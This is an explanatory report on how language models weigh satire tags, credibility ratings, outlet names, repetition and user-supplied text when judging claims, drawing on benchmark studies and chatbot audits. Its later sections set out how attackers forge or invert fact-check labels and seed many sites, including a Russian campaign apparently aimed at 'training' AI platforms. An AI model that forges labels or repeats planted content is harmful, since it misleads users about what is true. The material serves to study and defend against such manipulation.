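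The 10–15% figure is rough. Full Fact calls the survey small, and Full Fact itself judged whether the snippets misrepresented its work. It was also campaigning for Google to restore support for ClaimReview. Google replied that it uses such examples to improve its search features. The survey covered one fact-checker and one search engine, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

Even so, a rate of that size would matter to a model that read only snippets, because quotation causes errors mainly in one direction. A snippet that quotes a claim without the verdict makes the claim look true, which is misleading if the fact-checker rated it false. Suppose a fact-checker rates 80 claims false and 20 true, and search snippets reverse one in eight of the "false" ratings. Thirty snippets will then appear to support their claims, but ten of those will come from articles that rejected them. A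 snippet that clearly rejects the claim remains about as reliable as the fact-check.

An assistant can avoid most of this problem by opening the article, since Full Fact lists the claim and its own conclusion side by side at the top of the page. But the problem can return if an extraction tool keeps both sentences and drops the headings that mark one as the claim, or if a pipeline splits the page into passages and gives the model only the passage closest to the question. Developers who split fact-checks this way should attach the conclusion to every passage.

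### How well models recognise satire without a tag

A lost tag would matter less if models could recognise satire from the text, but how well they do this depends heavily on how much of the text they see. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single sentences from Romanian satirical and ordinary news, with the names of people, places and organisations removed. It scored the models by macro-F1, which averages performance on satirical and factual sentences, with 100 as a perfect score.

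| Model, without task-specific training | Romanian sentences | Mixed-language sentences checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 59.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 61.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 61.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | not tested | 59.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 58.3 |

Smădu and colleagues made the mixed-language set by replacing part of each Romanian sentence with English, German, French or Italian. Fine-tuning raised Gemma 4 31B to 78.3 on the Romanian sentences and 72.6 on the mixed ones, so part of the difficulty is that models without this training separate the categories differently from the annotators.

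These are much harder conditions than an assistant faces with a whole article. Smădu and colleagues removed the names so that models couldn't rely on them, citing earlier work in which satire detectors had learned to recognise particular sources instead of satire. An assistant can legitimately use the source's name. It also has more text to judge, whereas a single sentence from a satirical article may contain nothing funny.

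Large models explain satire well when given whole articles. Gupta and colleagues asked models to explain pieces from The Onion and its Australian counterpart, the Betoota Advocate. On 100 Betoota articles, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5 for identifying the real-world target and at least 4.9 for explaining the joke. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly scored around 2 for the target, and they frequently restated invented people and events as fact. The prompts already identified the articles as satire, so even an intact tag may not be enough for small models.

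The scores came from another model, Gemini 3 Flash, and humans checked only answers from one of the small models. The experiment also didn't test whether models can detect satire, since every article was satire. A large model that can explain a joke so well can probably recognise many jokes unprompted, but the Cwmbran story would still be hard to recognise. A town with a lot of roundabouts is only mildly funny, and a Guinness record for them is believable.

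### Real news taken for satire, and deception excused by a tag

A model that too readily classifies text as satire will reject true reports. On the Romanian data and its mixed-language versions, Smădu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini labeled 26–30% of factual sentences as satirical. The older Gemma 3 27B did so for 76% of the factual sentences in plain Romanian. RoLlama 3.1 8B, a small model, got worse when asked to reason step by step because it mistook colloquial expressions for satire.

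Satire is rare enough that a filter with such error rates would discard mostly ordinary pages. If one page in a hundred is satirical, and a detector flags all of those pages but also 28% of ordinary ones, about 96% of the pages it flags will be ordinary. Detectors should be more accurate on whole pages than on isolated sentences, but they would have to be far more accurate before a pipeline could safely discard everything they flag.

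Mistaken satire tags are most likely to mislead a model about true stories that sound strange. In the EBU study, a broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts had recently spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini said it was a misconception that astronauts had been stuck and suggested that the user might be thinking of science-fiction films. It made this error without a satire tag, and a mistaken tag on such a report could make the error more likely.

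A correct tag causes the same error if software applies it too widely. Cwmbran Life published one joke a year, so a developer who tagged the whole site as satire would cause its real local news to be treated as satire too. A filter that discarded articles containing the word "satire" would remove AFP's fact-check of the New York voter-fraud story, because the fact-check has that word in its headline. Tags should apply to single items, and the pipeline should record whether the publisher supplied the tag or software inferred it.

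The opposite error is to treat a satire notice as proof that a text is harmless. @SatireSquadHQ has such a notice, but it also puts a real broadcaster's logo on headlines that many people could believe. A publisher's admission that a story is invented is good evidence that it is invented, but much weaker evidence that the publisher expected readers to get the joke, since a profile notice is easy to add and can serve as an excuse.

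Researchers usually separate satire from fake news by intent. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, trained small classifiers to tell the two apart from the titles of 20,000 Reddit posts, and the best was right 87.6% of the time. Moderators need that distinction when deciding whether to punish an author. A user who asks whether the United States has reclassified Canada as high risk doesn't need it, because the headline is invented either way. CJME fact-checked the claim by searching the CBC site for the articles, finding none, and tracing the images to the account that made them. An assistant can likewise report that CBC didn't publish the story and that it came from an account that describes its posts as satire.

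## What models do when a label is present, changed or removed

Researchers can measure how much a model defers to a label by changing only the label and comparing the answers. Su and colleagues did this with a test called TRUSTSWAP, in which a model judges each claim twice from the same passages. Each passage is marked with its website's name and an outlet rating of "high", "medium", "low" or "unknown". Su and colleagues swap the high and low ratings before the second judgement. The models always output their most probable next token, so any difference between the two answers comes from the ratings.

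The test has 1,584 claims from three datasets: 984 real-world claims with evidence from the web (AVeriTeC), 400 claims whose sources often contradict each other (CONFACT), and 200 scientific claims with paper abstracts as evidence (SciFact). The ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check and from a hand-made list that rated journals, government sites and news agencies "high", mainstream news "medium", and tabloids and social media "low". High ratings were much more common than low ones. In 700 of the 984 AVeriTeC inputs, at least one source had a high rating and none had a low one, so the test mostly measures what happens when good sources get bad ratings.

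Su and colleagues tested five small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, and two versions of these that they had fine-tuned. The fifth was Veri-R1, a fact-checking model that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-3B.

### What changed when the ratings changed

Confidence and search requests, two of the models' three outputs, each moved in the sensible direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. When the ratings fell, the models became less confident and asked for more evidence, and when the ratings rose, they did the opposite. The exception was Veri-R1 on ten CONFACT claims. On the AVeriTeC claims, lower ratings reduced average confidence by 6.6 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 11.0 for Qwen3-8B. Even small models can therefore identify which end of such a scale indicates low credibility.

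The verdicts changed too, although the evidence was identical. The flip rate counts only claims on which the model's confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the swap. Across the three datasets and two prompts, the rate was 4–23% for the Qwen3 models and 16–50% for Veri-R1.

For the ICE gang-member claim, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B answered "supports" with a confidence of 0.95 and didn't ask for more evidence when ice.gov had high ratings. When the ratings were low, it answered "not enough information" with a confidence of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the training run, and asked for more evidence. The dataset's correct verdict is "supports", so the false low ratings led the model to the wrong answer. The input included the name ice.gov both times, so the model could have recognised it as a government site, but it followed the ratings.

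The two confidence scores in this example are hard to compare, because 0.95 was the model's confidence in "supports" and 0.3 to 0.5 was its confidence in "not enough information". The average changes in confidence have the same problem. On inputs whose ratings fell, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B lost 7.3 points of confidence on average. If every switch to "not enough information" lowered confidence as much as in the ICE example, those switches would account for roughly half of the 7.3 points. So confidence and verdict are less separate in these models than one would infer from the 49 out of 50.

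Removing the ratings had nearly as much effect as swapping them. When Su and colleagues set every rating to "unknown", the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B changed 7.9% of its confident verdicts, compared with 8.9% when the ratings were swapped. Lowering "high" to "medium" and "medium" to "low" changed 4.6%. If a pipeline loses the ratings before they reach the model, some verdicts will therefore change even though the evidence is the same.

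### Reversals and abstentions

A flip can be a reversal, from "supports" to "refutes" or back, or a switch to or from "not enough information". Under the weaker contract, a model may abstain when sources have low ratings, but it may not reverse its verdict. The table shows the results for the AVeriTeC claims as percentages of confident verdicts. The plain prompt explained the ratings without advice, while the other prompt told the model how to use them.

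| Model | All flips, plain prompt | Reversals, plain prompt | All flips, prompt with the rule | Reversals, prompt with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6 | 1.2 | 19.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 8.9 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 4.2 | 15.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 15.0 | 2.6 | 22.6 | 2.3 |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3 | 2.6 | 25.0 | 6.0 |

Most flips involved abstention. Under the weaker contract, the Qwen3 models were wrong in at most 4.2% of their confident verdicts in any dataset, and Veri-R1 was wrong in at most 7.3%.

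Su and colleagues argue that the reversals are plain errors. For the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, 74% of them occurred on inputs with high-rated sources and no low-rated ones, where the swap lowers all the high ratings and should only weaken the support for a verdict. But these inputs could also contain sources with medium or unknown ratings, which the swap doesn't change. For example, a news agency might support a claim that a mainstream newspaper contradicts. If the swap lowers the agency's rating from "high" to "low", the newspaper then has the better rating, and a model that weighs its sources should side with the newspaper. Some of the reversals may therefore be reasonable, but the published figures don't show how many.

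One reversal that Su and colleagues describe in detail involved the claim that people had not practised social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. All the evidence contradicted this, including a passage about the church limiting attendance because of social distancing and a Facebook page on which the pastor referred to it. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B answered "supports" with a confidence of 0.95 when the Facebook page had a low rating, and correctly answered "refutes" with the same confidence when the rating was high. Giving more weight to a source that contradicts the claim should make "refutes" more likely. The serious error was the "supports" answer, which was wrong whatever the ratings were, since no evidence supported the claim.

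False ratings also reduced accuracy less than the flip rates would lead one to expect. For the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, the swap lowered accuracy on supported claims from 49.2% to 45.2%. Accuracy on refuted claims stayed at about 70%, and accuracy on claims without enough evidence rose from 66.2% to 68.5%. The main harm from wrongly low ratings was that the model more often failed to confirm claims its evidence supported.

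A flip rate alone can't show that a model defers too much. The right rate is zero under the strict contract, but under Bayes' rule a lower rating should make some claims too uncertain to justify a verdict. TRUSTSWAP measures how much the ratings influence the model. Researchers would also need to know how often the rated sites are wrong to judge whether a rate of 8% or 15% is too high.

### Why telling the models the rule made flips more common

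The second prompt stated the strict contract, including the sentence "Do not let the trust label flip the verdict." But flip rates rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. For the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the AVeriTeC claims, the rate rose from 8.9% to 20.0%.

This is probably because the rest of the prompt told the model to ask for more evidence "rather than committing to a definitive verdict" if only low-trust sources supported or refuted a claim. A model that follows this advice will often abstain when its sources' ratings fall, which TRUSTSWAP counts as a flip. Abstentions made up 18.6 of the 20.0 percentage points. Qwen3-8B's requests for more evidence also rose by 73.6 percentage points when the ratings fell, compared with 11.7 under the plain prompt.

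Su and colleagues conclude that prompting alone isn't enough, but their result supports only the narrower conclusion that models will give a forbidden response when the prompt goes on to recommend something close to it. The instruction may have helped Qwen3-8B where it was clear, since reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.3%, but Veri-R1's reversals more than doubled. A prompt that gave the rule without the advice on low-trust sources would have better tested whether models can follow the rule.

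### Why reinforcement learning made flips more common

In reinforcement learning, a model tries several answers to each training example, and software rewards the better ones. Su and colleagues rewarded correct verdicts, the right output format and citing the right evidence. The reward did not depend on ratings, but after 25 training steps the flip rate of Qwen3-8B had risen from 10.5% to 15.0% on the AVeriTeC claims. They repeated the training five times and tested each result on every combination of dataset and prompt. The flip rate was higher than the original model's in all 30 cases. For Qwen3-4B, the changes were small, with some increases and some decreases.

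All of the increase at 8B came from switches to or from "not enough information", which rose from 6.3% to 12.5% of confident verdicts. Reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, so the training improved the model by the standard of the weaker contract.

The increase more likely came from training making the model readier to abstain in general than from the model learning that low ratings always went with "refutes" in the training claims. If it had learned that connection, it should have reversed more verdicts when ratings fell, but reversals became rarer. Meanwhile, the share of claims to which it answered "not enough information" rose from 16% to 26%. Su and colleagues had resampled the training claims so that this was the right answer for 30% of them, which may have taught the model to use it more. When a model is often close to abstaining, a rating needs to have only a small effect to make it abstain.

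### Outlet names without a rating

Most pipelines don't attach a rating, so the model sees only the outlet's name. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a benchmark called Learn2Discern to measure how much the name matters. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them what number a news site had given, and asked them to answer again. They used 132 real sites, chosen so that popular and obscure outlets were equally likely to be reliable according to Lin and colleagues' composite score. The number attributed to the site was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. They ran about 670,000 trials.

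The main measure, source discernment, is the rank correlation between how far the model moved its answer and how reliable the outlet is. It would be 1 if the model always moved further for a more reliable outlet, and 0 if reliability made no difference. A similar measure, truth discernment, is the correlation between how far the model moved and how much closer to the truth the outlet's number was than the model's own. Suppose a model thinks Africa has 50 countries, when the true number is 54. An outlet that gives 53 is three countries closer to the truth than the model is, and an outlet that gives 40 is ten countries further away, so the model should move more for the first outlet.

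| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct first answers kept when an outlet contradicted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.019 | −0.007 | 54% |

Source discernment was between 0.026 and 0.043 for the other seven models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen2.5-7B). Larger and newer models were generally better at moving towards the truth and keeping correct answers, but not at distinguishing between outlets. GPT-5 had lower source discernment than GPT-4o. This may be partly because GPT-5 seldom gave up a correct answer for any outlet, so an outlet's reliability had less room to affect its answers.

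The correlations probably understate how much models use the source, because they pool raw changes in answers to questions with very different scales. Suppose a model always moves its answer halfway to a reliable outlet's number and a quarter of the way to an unreliable one's. For either outlet, it will move by a few units when the answer is about 50 and by millions when the question is about the size of a country's economy, so the variation in scale hides the difference between outlets. The same problem affects truth discernment, because a model that always moves a fixed fraction of the way will change its answer most in response to the most extreme numbers.

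Another of their measures avoids the problem by comparing outlets on the same question and with the same size of error. The models moved further for the more reliable outlet in 51–52% of these pairs, where chance is 50%. Ties counted as half, which could have pulled the figure towards 50%, because models kept their first answer in nearly half of all trials. But even if half the pairs were ties, 52% overall would mean that models moved further for the more reliable outlet in only 54% of the rest, so the finding that reliability hardly matters is sound.

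Popularity correlated slightly more strongly than reliability with how far models moved (0.07 compared with 0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues measured popularity by how prominently other sites link to an outlet, and they suspect that models learned to treat it as a sign of trustworthiness. But a correlation of 0.07 explains only about half a percent of the variation, so the models mostly ignored the source.

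Of the 144 people who saw the final wording of the question on sources, 96% agreed that a chatbot should be swayed more by a reliable source, and 83% said they would trust it less if it were not.

### Knowing which outlets are reliable and using that knowledge

A model can ignore reliability because it misjudges the outlets or because it doesn't apply its own judgement. To tell these apart, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted models to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1, then answer again, changing their answer more if the outlet was reliable. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the composite scores, so they carry some information about which outlets are reliable but are often wrong.

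With this prompt, source discernment rose to 0.089, which is still very low. When Ashkinaze and colleagues replaced the composite scores with the model's own ratings, the correlation rose to 0.46. Models therefore apply their own ratings of outlets to a fair extent once a prompt has made them write those ratings down, and much of the remaining problem is that the ratings are wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues take the large gap between 0.46 and 1 as evidence that models also fail to apply their ratings, but even a model that applied them perfectly would fall short of 1 because of the differences in scale.

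The 0.46 may also be too high, because the model rated the outlet after seeing the outlet's number. A plausible number could have raised both the rating and the movement, much as people's trust in a speaker shifted in Collins and colleagues' experiment. A cleaner experiment would collect the ratings in a separate conversation, before the model saw any claims.

The other prompts had mixed results. Asking models to think step by step improved their handling of true and false numbers. Asking them to first check whether their original answer was correct helped them keep more correct answers. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating, with the outlet's reliability as the strength of the evidence, improved source discernment, but it also made the models change their answers too much overall and give up more correct ones. That prompt didn't provide the likelihood ratios the models needed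 to apply Bayes' rule.

Models might also have ignored the outlets because only the user had told them what an outlet said. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, presenting the number as a verified search finding or as a retrieved snippet. Source discernment stayed between 0.002 and 0.037, and none of the values was clearly different from zero.

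The models used outside information worst on subjects they knew little about, where good source judgement would be most useful. Across 65 combinations of model and dataset, models with more accurate first answers tended to have a better balance between helpful and harmful changes to those answers (a correlation of 0.58).

### Kinds of source, and the effect of repetition

Names have a much clearer effect when they reveal the type of source and the model has no other evidence to use. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave models two tables that disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth, about an invented person, building or event. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, named person or social media user, and the model had to choose between the two answers. They measured how much adding the sources changed the probability of an answer,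 averaged over both orders of the tables. If a model gave an answer a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when that answer came from a civil registry and the other from a social media user, its preference for the registry would be 15 percentage points.

The 13 models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. All of them preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second and individuals last, and 11 of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The newspapers and accounts were fictional, so the models could not have learned in training that they were popular. The circulation or follower count itself made the models favour a source, which may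 be related to the effect of popularity in Learn2Discern.

Schuster and colleagues describe these preferences without endorsing them, and note that a government agency can be captured by the interests it should regulate. The ranking is reasonable for a date of birth, which a registry would know. But an agency reporting how many gang members it has removed may have both the best data and a motive to exaggerate.

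When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models preferred the same source as in the choice between tables, and more strongly, in 139 of 195 comparisons. In 38, the stated preference was the opposite of the one the model had acted on. Developers therefore can't rely on asking a model to find out how it will treat a source.

A small amount of repetition was enough to overturn the ranking. When two social media users gave the same table and a government agency gave a different one, all 13 models preferred the users' table. Two sources that agree can be better evidence than one, but the models were responding mostly to the repeated text, not to the number of sources. When Schuster and colleagues printed the users' table only once, with both names above it, the models preferred the agency's table again. When they printed the table twice and attributed both copies to the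 same user, the models preferred the user's table. The average shift from the original preference was 34 points for two users with two tables, 30 for one user with two tables, and only 6 for two users with one table.

Printing one user's table a second time adds no evidence, just as copying a label adds none. Counting the copy as extra evidence is an error that matters for retrieval, because search engines often return several copies of one story. An assistant that found three copies of the Cwmbran roundabout record and one correction would be in much the same position as these models.

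Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore repetition. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better in Gemma 3 4B, the only model they tried it on. They trained it to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the original model had answered without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 78–79%. It also worked when the sources were government agencies and social media users, although the training had used only newspapers and named people.

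These conditions were artificial because the models had to choose an answer, saw tables instead of articles and had no room to reason. When a version of the test allowed them to decline, most still rarely did, even when neither table had a source and nothing favoured either answer. OLMo-2 7B gave declining a probability of 0.2%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest probability, 59% without sources and 46% with them.

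### Hearsay, and text from the user

Jhang's experiment, which included newer models than the others described here, found that most models moved less when a statement began with "Someone said that". The phrase reduced the movement by 5.4 points out of 25.3, or about a fifth, for GPT-6.1 Sol, and by about a seventh for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It produced no clear reduction for gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3.5-4B. A statement attributed to an anonymous "someone" therefore kept at least three quarters of the influence of a plain statement in the most capable models tested.

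The phrase made models change their estimates less, and it also made them more likely to change them in the wrong direction, for example by rating a statement more probable after receiving evidence against it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this with 7.9% of the plain statements and 12.5% of the reported ones. The model may sometimes have taken the phrase as a hint that the information was false. If so, reporting a "false" verdict in vague terms could occasionally make the claim more believable to a model.

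In several models, the phrase also weakened evidence against a statement more than evidence for it. With GPT-6.1 Sol, evidence against a statement lowered its probability by 24.7 points when stated plainly and 16.5 when reported, while evidence for it raised the probability by 25.9 points when stated plainly and 23.3 when reported. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed a similar difference. A "false" label is evidence against a claim, so a pipeline that attributes labels vaguely could weaken "false" labels more than "true" ones. Jhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and it was reversed in OLMo-2-7B, so it needs a separate test with named issuers.

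Models also treat a passage differently depending on who supplies it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That’s a Problem!*, took questions about Wikipedia articles and made two versions of each passage, one with the correct answer and one with a false one. They put one version in the user's message and the other among the retrieved documents. They tested ChatGPT-3.5, Gemma, Mistral, Vicuna and two sizes of Llama 2, all now old. Every model was more likely to be wrong when the false version came from the user, in some cases up to three times as likely. Models also corrected more of their errors when the true version came from the user.

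The models gave more weight to whatever the user supplied, which Li and colleagues call authority bias even though no expert or institution was involved. Position in the prompt may explain part of the effect, since in their main illustration the user's text comes before the question and the retrieved text comes after it. They found the same bias in Llama 3 8B. If newer models share it, they could give a label more weight when a user pastes it into a conversation than when it appears in a retrieved page, even though the user may have copied it from a page that forged it.

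### Why ratings move models more than names do

These results seem to conflict. In TRUSTSWAP, models changed their verdicts because of a single word. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, they followed a clear ranking of sources, and in Learn2Discern they almost ignored the source. Three differences between the experiments can explain this.

A rating gives the model an estimate of a source's reliability. With only an outlet's name, the model has to recall information about the outlet, estimate its reliability and then apply that estimate. Learn2Discern suggests that models often skip these steps unless prompted to take them. A civil registry's name is closer to a rating because it describes the kind of source.

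The amount of other evidence also differed. The people in the tables were invented, so the model could not have learned anything about them, and the two tables were equally plausible. The model could only choose between them by their source. In Learn2Discern, the model had already given an answer and often had good reason to keep it. A source should also have more effect under Bayes' rule when the question is open than when the model can answer it.

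The experiments also measured different things. Schuster and colleagues recorded small changes in the probability of an answer, which can reveal a preference too weak to alter what the model writes. Learn2Discern used only the number the model wrote, so it would have missed many such changes.

Developers face a trade-off between giving a model outlet names and giving it ratings. A model that receives only names will probably treat good and bad outlets much alike, and may be influenced by popularity or by the number of copies. Explicit ratings do affect the model's confidence and its decision to search, but a wrong rating can change a correct verdict, as in the ICE example. Asking the model to rate each outlet itself removes the need for an external label, but its ratings are only moderately accurate.

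It is unclear how far this applies to the newest models. TRUSTSWAP showed explicit ratings only to small Qwen models, and Qwen3-8B had to answer without reasoning first. The most recent model in Learn2Discern was GPT-5. Jhang included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the only source was an anonymous "someone". A more capable model might check ice.gov's rating against what it knows about the site, or open the page. It might also defer to the rating more, since Qwen3-8B changed more verdicts than Qwen3-4B when the ratings changed. But two sizes of one model family are too few to establish a trend, and more capable models were not consistently better at telling good outlets from bad ones.

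## Forged and inverted labels, and how to check that a label is genuine

A single word such as "low" beside a website's name can change a small model's verdict, so anyone who wants an assistant to repeat a false story has a reason to forge labels. Label spoofing means making a label appear to come from an issuer that never gave it, or inventing an issuer that looks credible. Label inversion means giving a claim the opposite of the label the evidence warrants, such as marking a true claim "false".

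*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter the claim, the retrieved evidence, or matched pairs of the two. In this scheme, a forged label is an attack on evidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) counts 53 attacks in that survey and notes that fewer than a quarter have a corresponding defence. For protecting an assistant, sorting forged labels by what the attacker controls is more useful, because that determines which check will expose them.

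### What the attacker controls

| The attacker controls | What he can do | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| One page of his own | Print a verdict under a real fact-checker's name, in the text or in the page's code | Looking for the verdict on the fact-checker's own site |
| A site that poses as an issuer | Publish verdicts under an invented name, or one close to a real name | Finding out who runs the site |
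| A copy of labeled content, or the pipeline's label database | Reverse or delete a genuine label | Comparing the copy with the original |
| Several sites | Make fake issuers agree with each other | Tracing them to a common owner or source |

Anyone can easily forge a label on their own page. The blogger who repeated the New York voter-fraud story could write that AFP had rated it true. AFP's article says the opposite, so an assistant that opened it would discover the forgery. The forgery is harder to detect if AFP never checked the claim, because the assistant then finds nothing that contradicts the blogger.

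Some forgers imitate news outlets in the same way. Euronews (2025) describes a fake report in the style of the Romanian outlet Digi24, with an AI-generated voice, in which the speaker of Moldova's parliament compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated it as fact. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Meta AI credited the French magazine Le Point with a report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Le Point had never published such a report, but a network of pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video imitating the magazine.

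To invert a label, an attacker has to distort a genuine source. The Bloomberg investigation *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions. The files included plans for fake think tanks. One website, calling itself the World Center for Strategic Studies, summarised a paper presented at a French research institute and concluded that Europe faced a political and economic crisis, although the paper had not concluded this. An attacker could rewrite a fact-check in the same way. He could also delete a label simply by copying the page without it, as people already do by accident with satire.

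The same files describe an attempt to control many sources at once, with Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and think tanks in several languages. A planning document for Germany said the project had created 200,000 web pages and set a goal of "training" six AI platforms a month. Bloomberg confirmed that 42 websites in the files' screenshots had existed. But the files are a contractor's plans and progress reports, and they don't show that any chatbot changed its answers.

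### An imitation fact-checking network

War on Fakes, Russia's best-known imitation fact-checker, began as a Telegram channel on 23 February 2022, the day before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By early May it had over 700,000 subscribers and websites in six languages, according to DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal*. The channel described itself as apolitical, but Russian embassies and other official accounts promoted it.

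DFRLab found that such outlets publish three kinds of fact-check: accurate or partly accurate ones, false ones that reject real news, and rebuttals of "Ukrainian disinformation" that Ukraine never spread. This mixture would mislead a model that judged issuers by their overall record. Suppose an imitation fact-checker publishes 80 sound verdicts on miscellaneous rumours and 20 false ones on reports of war crimes. Its record is 80% accurate, but its "false" verdicts on war-crimes reports are worthless. Rebuttals of invented disinformation would improve its record too, because the claims they reject are false, even though Ukraine never made them. A model therefore has to judge an issuer subject by subject, and give little weight to its verdicts on subjects in which its owner has a stake.

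The Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN) copies the form of a professional alliance. Its abbreviation differs by one letter from that of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), the alliance that the Poynter Institute founded in 2015. TASS, Russia's state news agency, and ANO Dialog, a nonprofit, founded GFCN, and both have close ties to the Kremlin. They signed a memorandum in November 2024, and Russia's foreign ministry announced the network's website the following April. DW's *Is Russia's new fact-checking platform credible?* (2025) reports that the EU sanctioned ANO Dialog in 2023 for spreading disinformation and for running War on Fakes.

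GFCN and the IFCN both have a code of standards, but Rosauro (2025), writing for the Brazilian fact-checker Lupa, found that their rules differ. The IFCN and its European counterpart admit only registered organisations and require them to be open about their sources and to strive for non-partisanship. GFCN also admits individuals, sets no criteria for citing sources and treats fact-checking as a matter of national sovereignty. Of the 60 items on GFCN's website on 22 August 2025, only 19 were fact-checks, and another 20 were about the network's own initiatives and reports.

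GFCN's articles also break its own code. Nilsson-Julien's *Russia launches fact-checking website which conceals pro-Kremlin narratives* describes one that called the seizure of homes in occupied Mariupol legal. The article ended with a note that it reflected the author's personal position, although GFCN's code prohibits fact-checkers from expressing personal opinions.

Several of GFCN's articles would be awkward for an assistant that searched for fact-checks:

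- One claimed to refute a story in the British tabloid The Sun about an assassination attempt on Vladimir Putin. The Sun had reported a fire in a limousine and had not called it an attack.
- One accused the Norwegian broadcaster NRK of lying when it reported that ChatGPT advanced Russian interests. It left out the investigation on which NRK had based its report.
- One took Donald Trump's side after the Spanish fact-checker Maldita rejected his claim that only 4% of Ukrainians supported President Zelensky. It dismissed the telephone poll that Maldita had used, but offered no other poll.

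If a model reads only the verdicts, the dispute over Zelensky looks like a disagreement between two fact-checkers. Their articles show that one cites a poll and the other gives no figures.

Alexandre Guerreiro, a Portuguese lawyer and GFCN member, denies that the network spreads propaganda. He told Rosauro that critics should name the publications and say what is untrue in them. This is reasonable, and DW has done it in at least one case. A GFCN article cited the 2024 Eurobarometer survey to claim that only 22% of Romanians supported aid to refugees and only 14% backed the EU's actions on Ukraine. DW looked up the survey and found much higher support. Critics chose which articles to examine, so nobody can calculate the network's error rate from their findings.

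Outlet ratings also cover organizations that imitate genuine label issuers. Media Bias/Fact Check rates GFCN "Questionable" in *Global Fact Checking Network*, citing investigations by DW and Reporters Without Borders. A model that has read those investigations should not count the rating as separate evidence.

Resemblance to a famous name is a poor test, by itself, of whether a label is genuine. The Arab Fact-Checkers Network (AFCN) also differs from the IFCN by one letter. According to its *About* page, an Arab association of investigative reporters leads the network, which grew out of the wave of misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Software that rejected near-matches to "IFCN" would discard this genuine regional network along with the Russian one.

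### How much of this material reaches chatbots

Most of the measurements come from the rating company NewsGuard. In March 2025 it tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish Russian news and Telegram content. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the network aims more to influence chatbots than to persuade people. NewsGuard reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

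NewsGuard's broader audit in August 2025 covered false claims on many news topics. According to the Ukrainian outlet Mezha, chatbots repeated 35% of them on average, up from 18% a year earlier, with rates ranging from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise to chatbots declining fewer questions and being able to search the web. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026.

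*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in a Harvard Kennedy School journal, found a much lower figure. The researchers put 13 questions about Kremlin disinformation to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, running four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, and four of those 34 used the sites to support disinformation.

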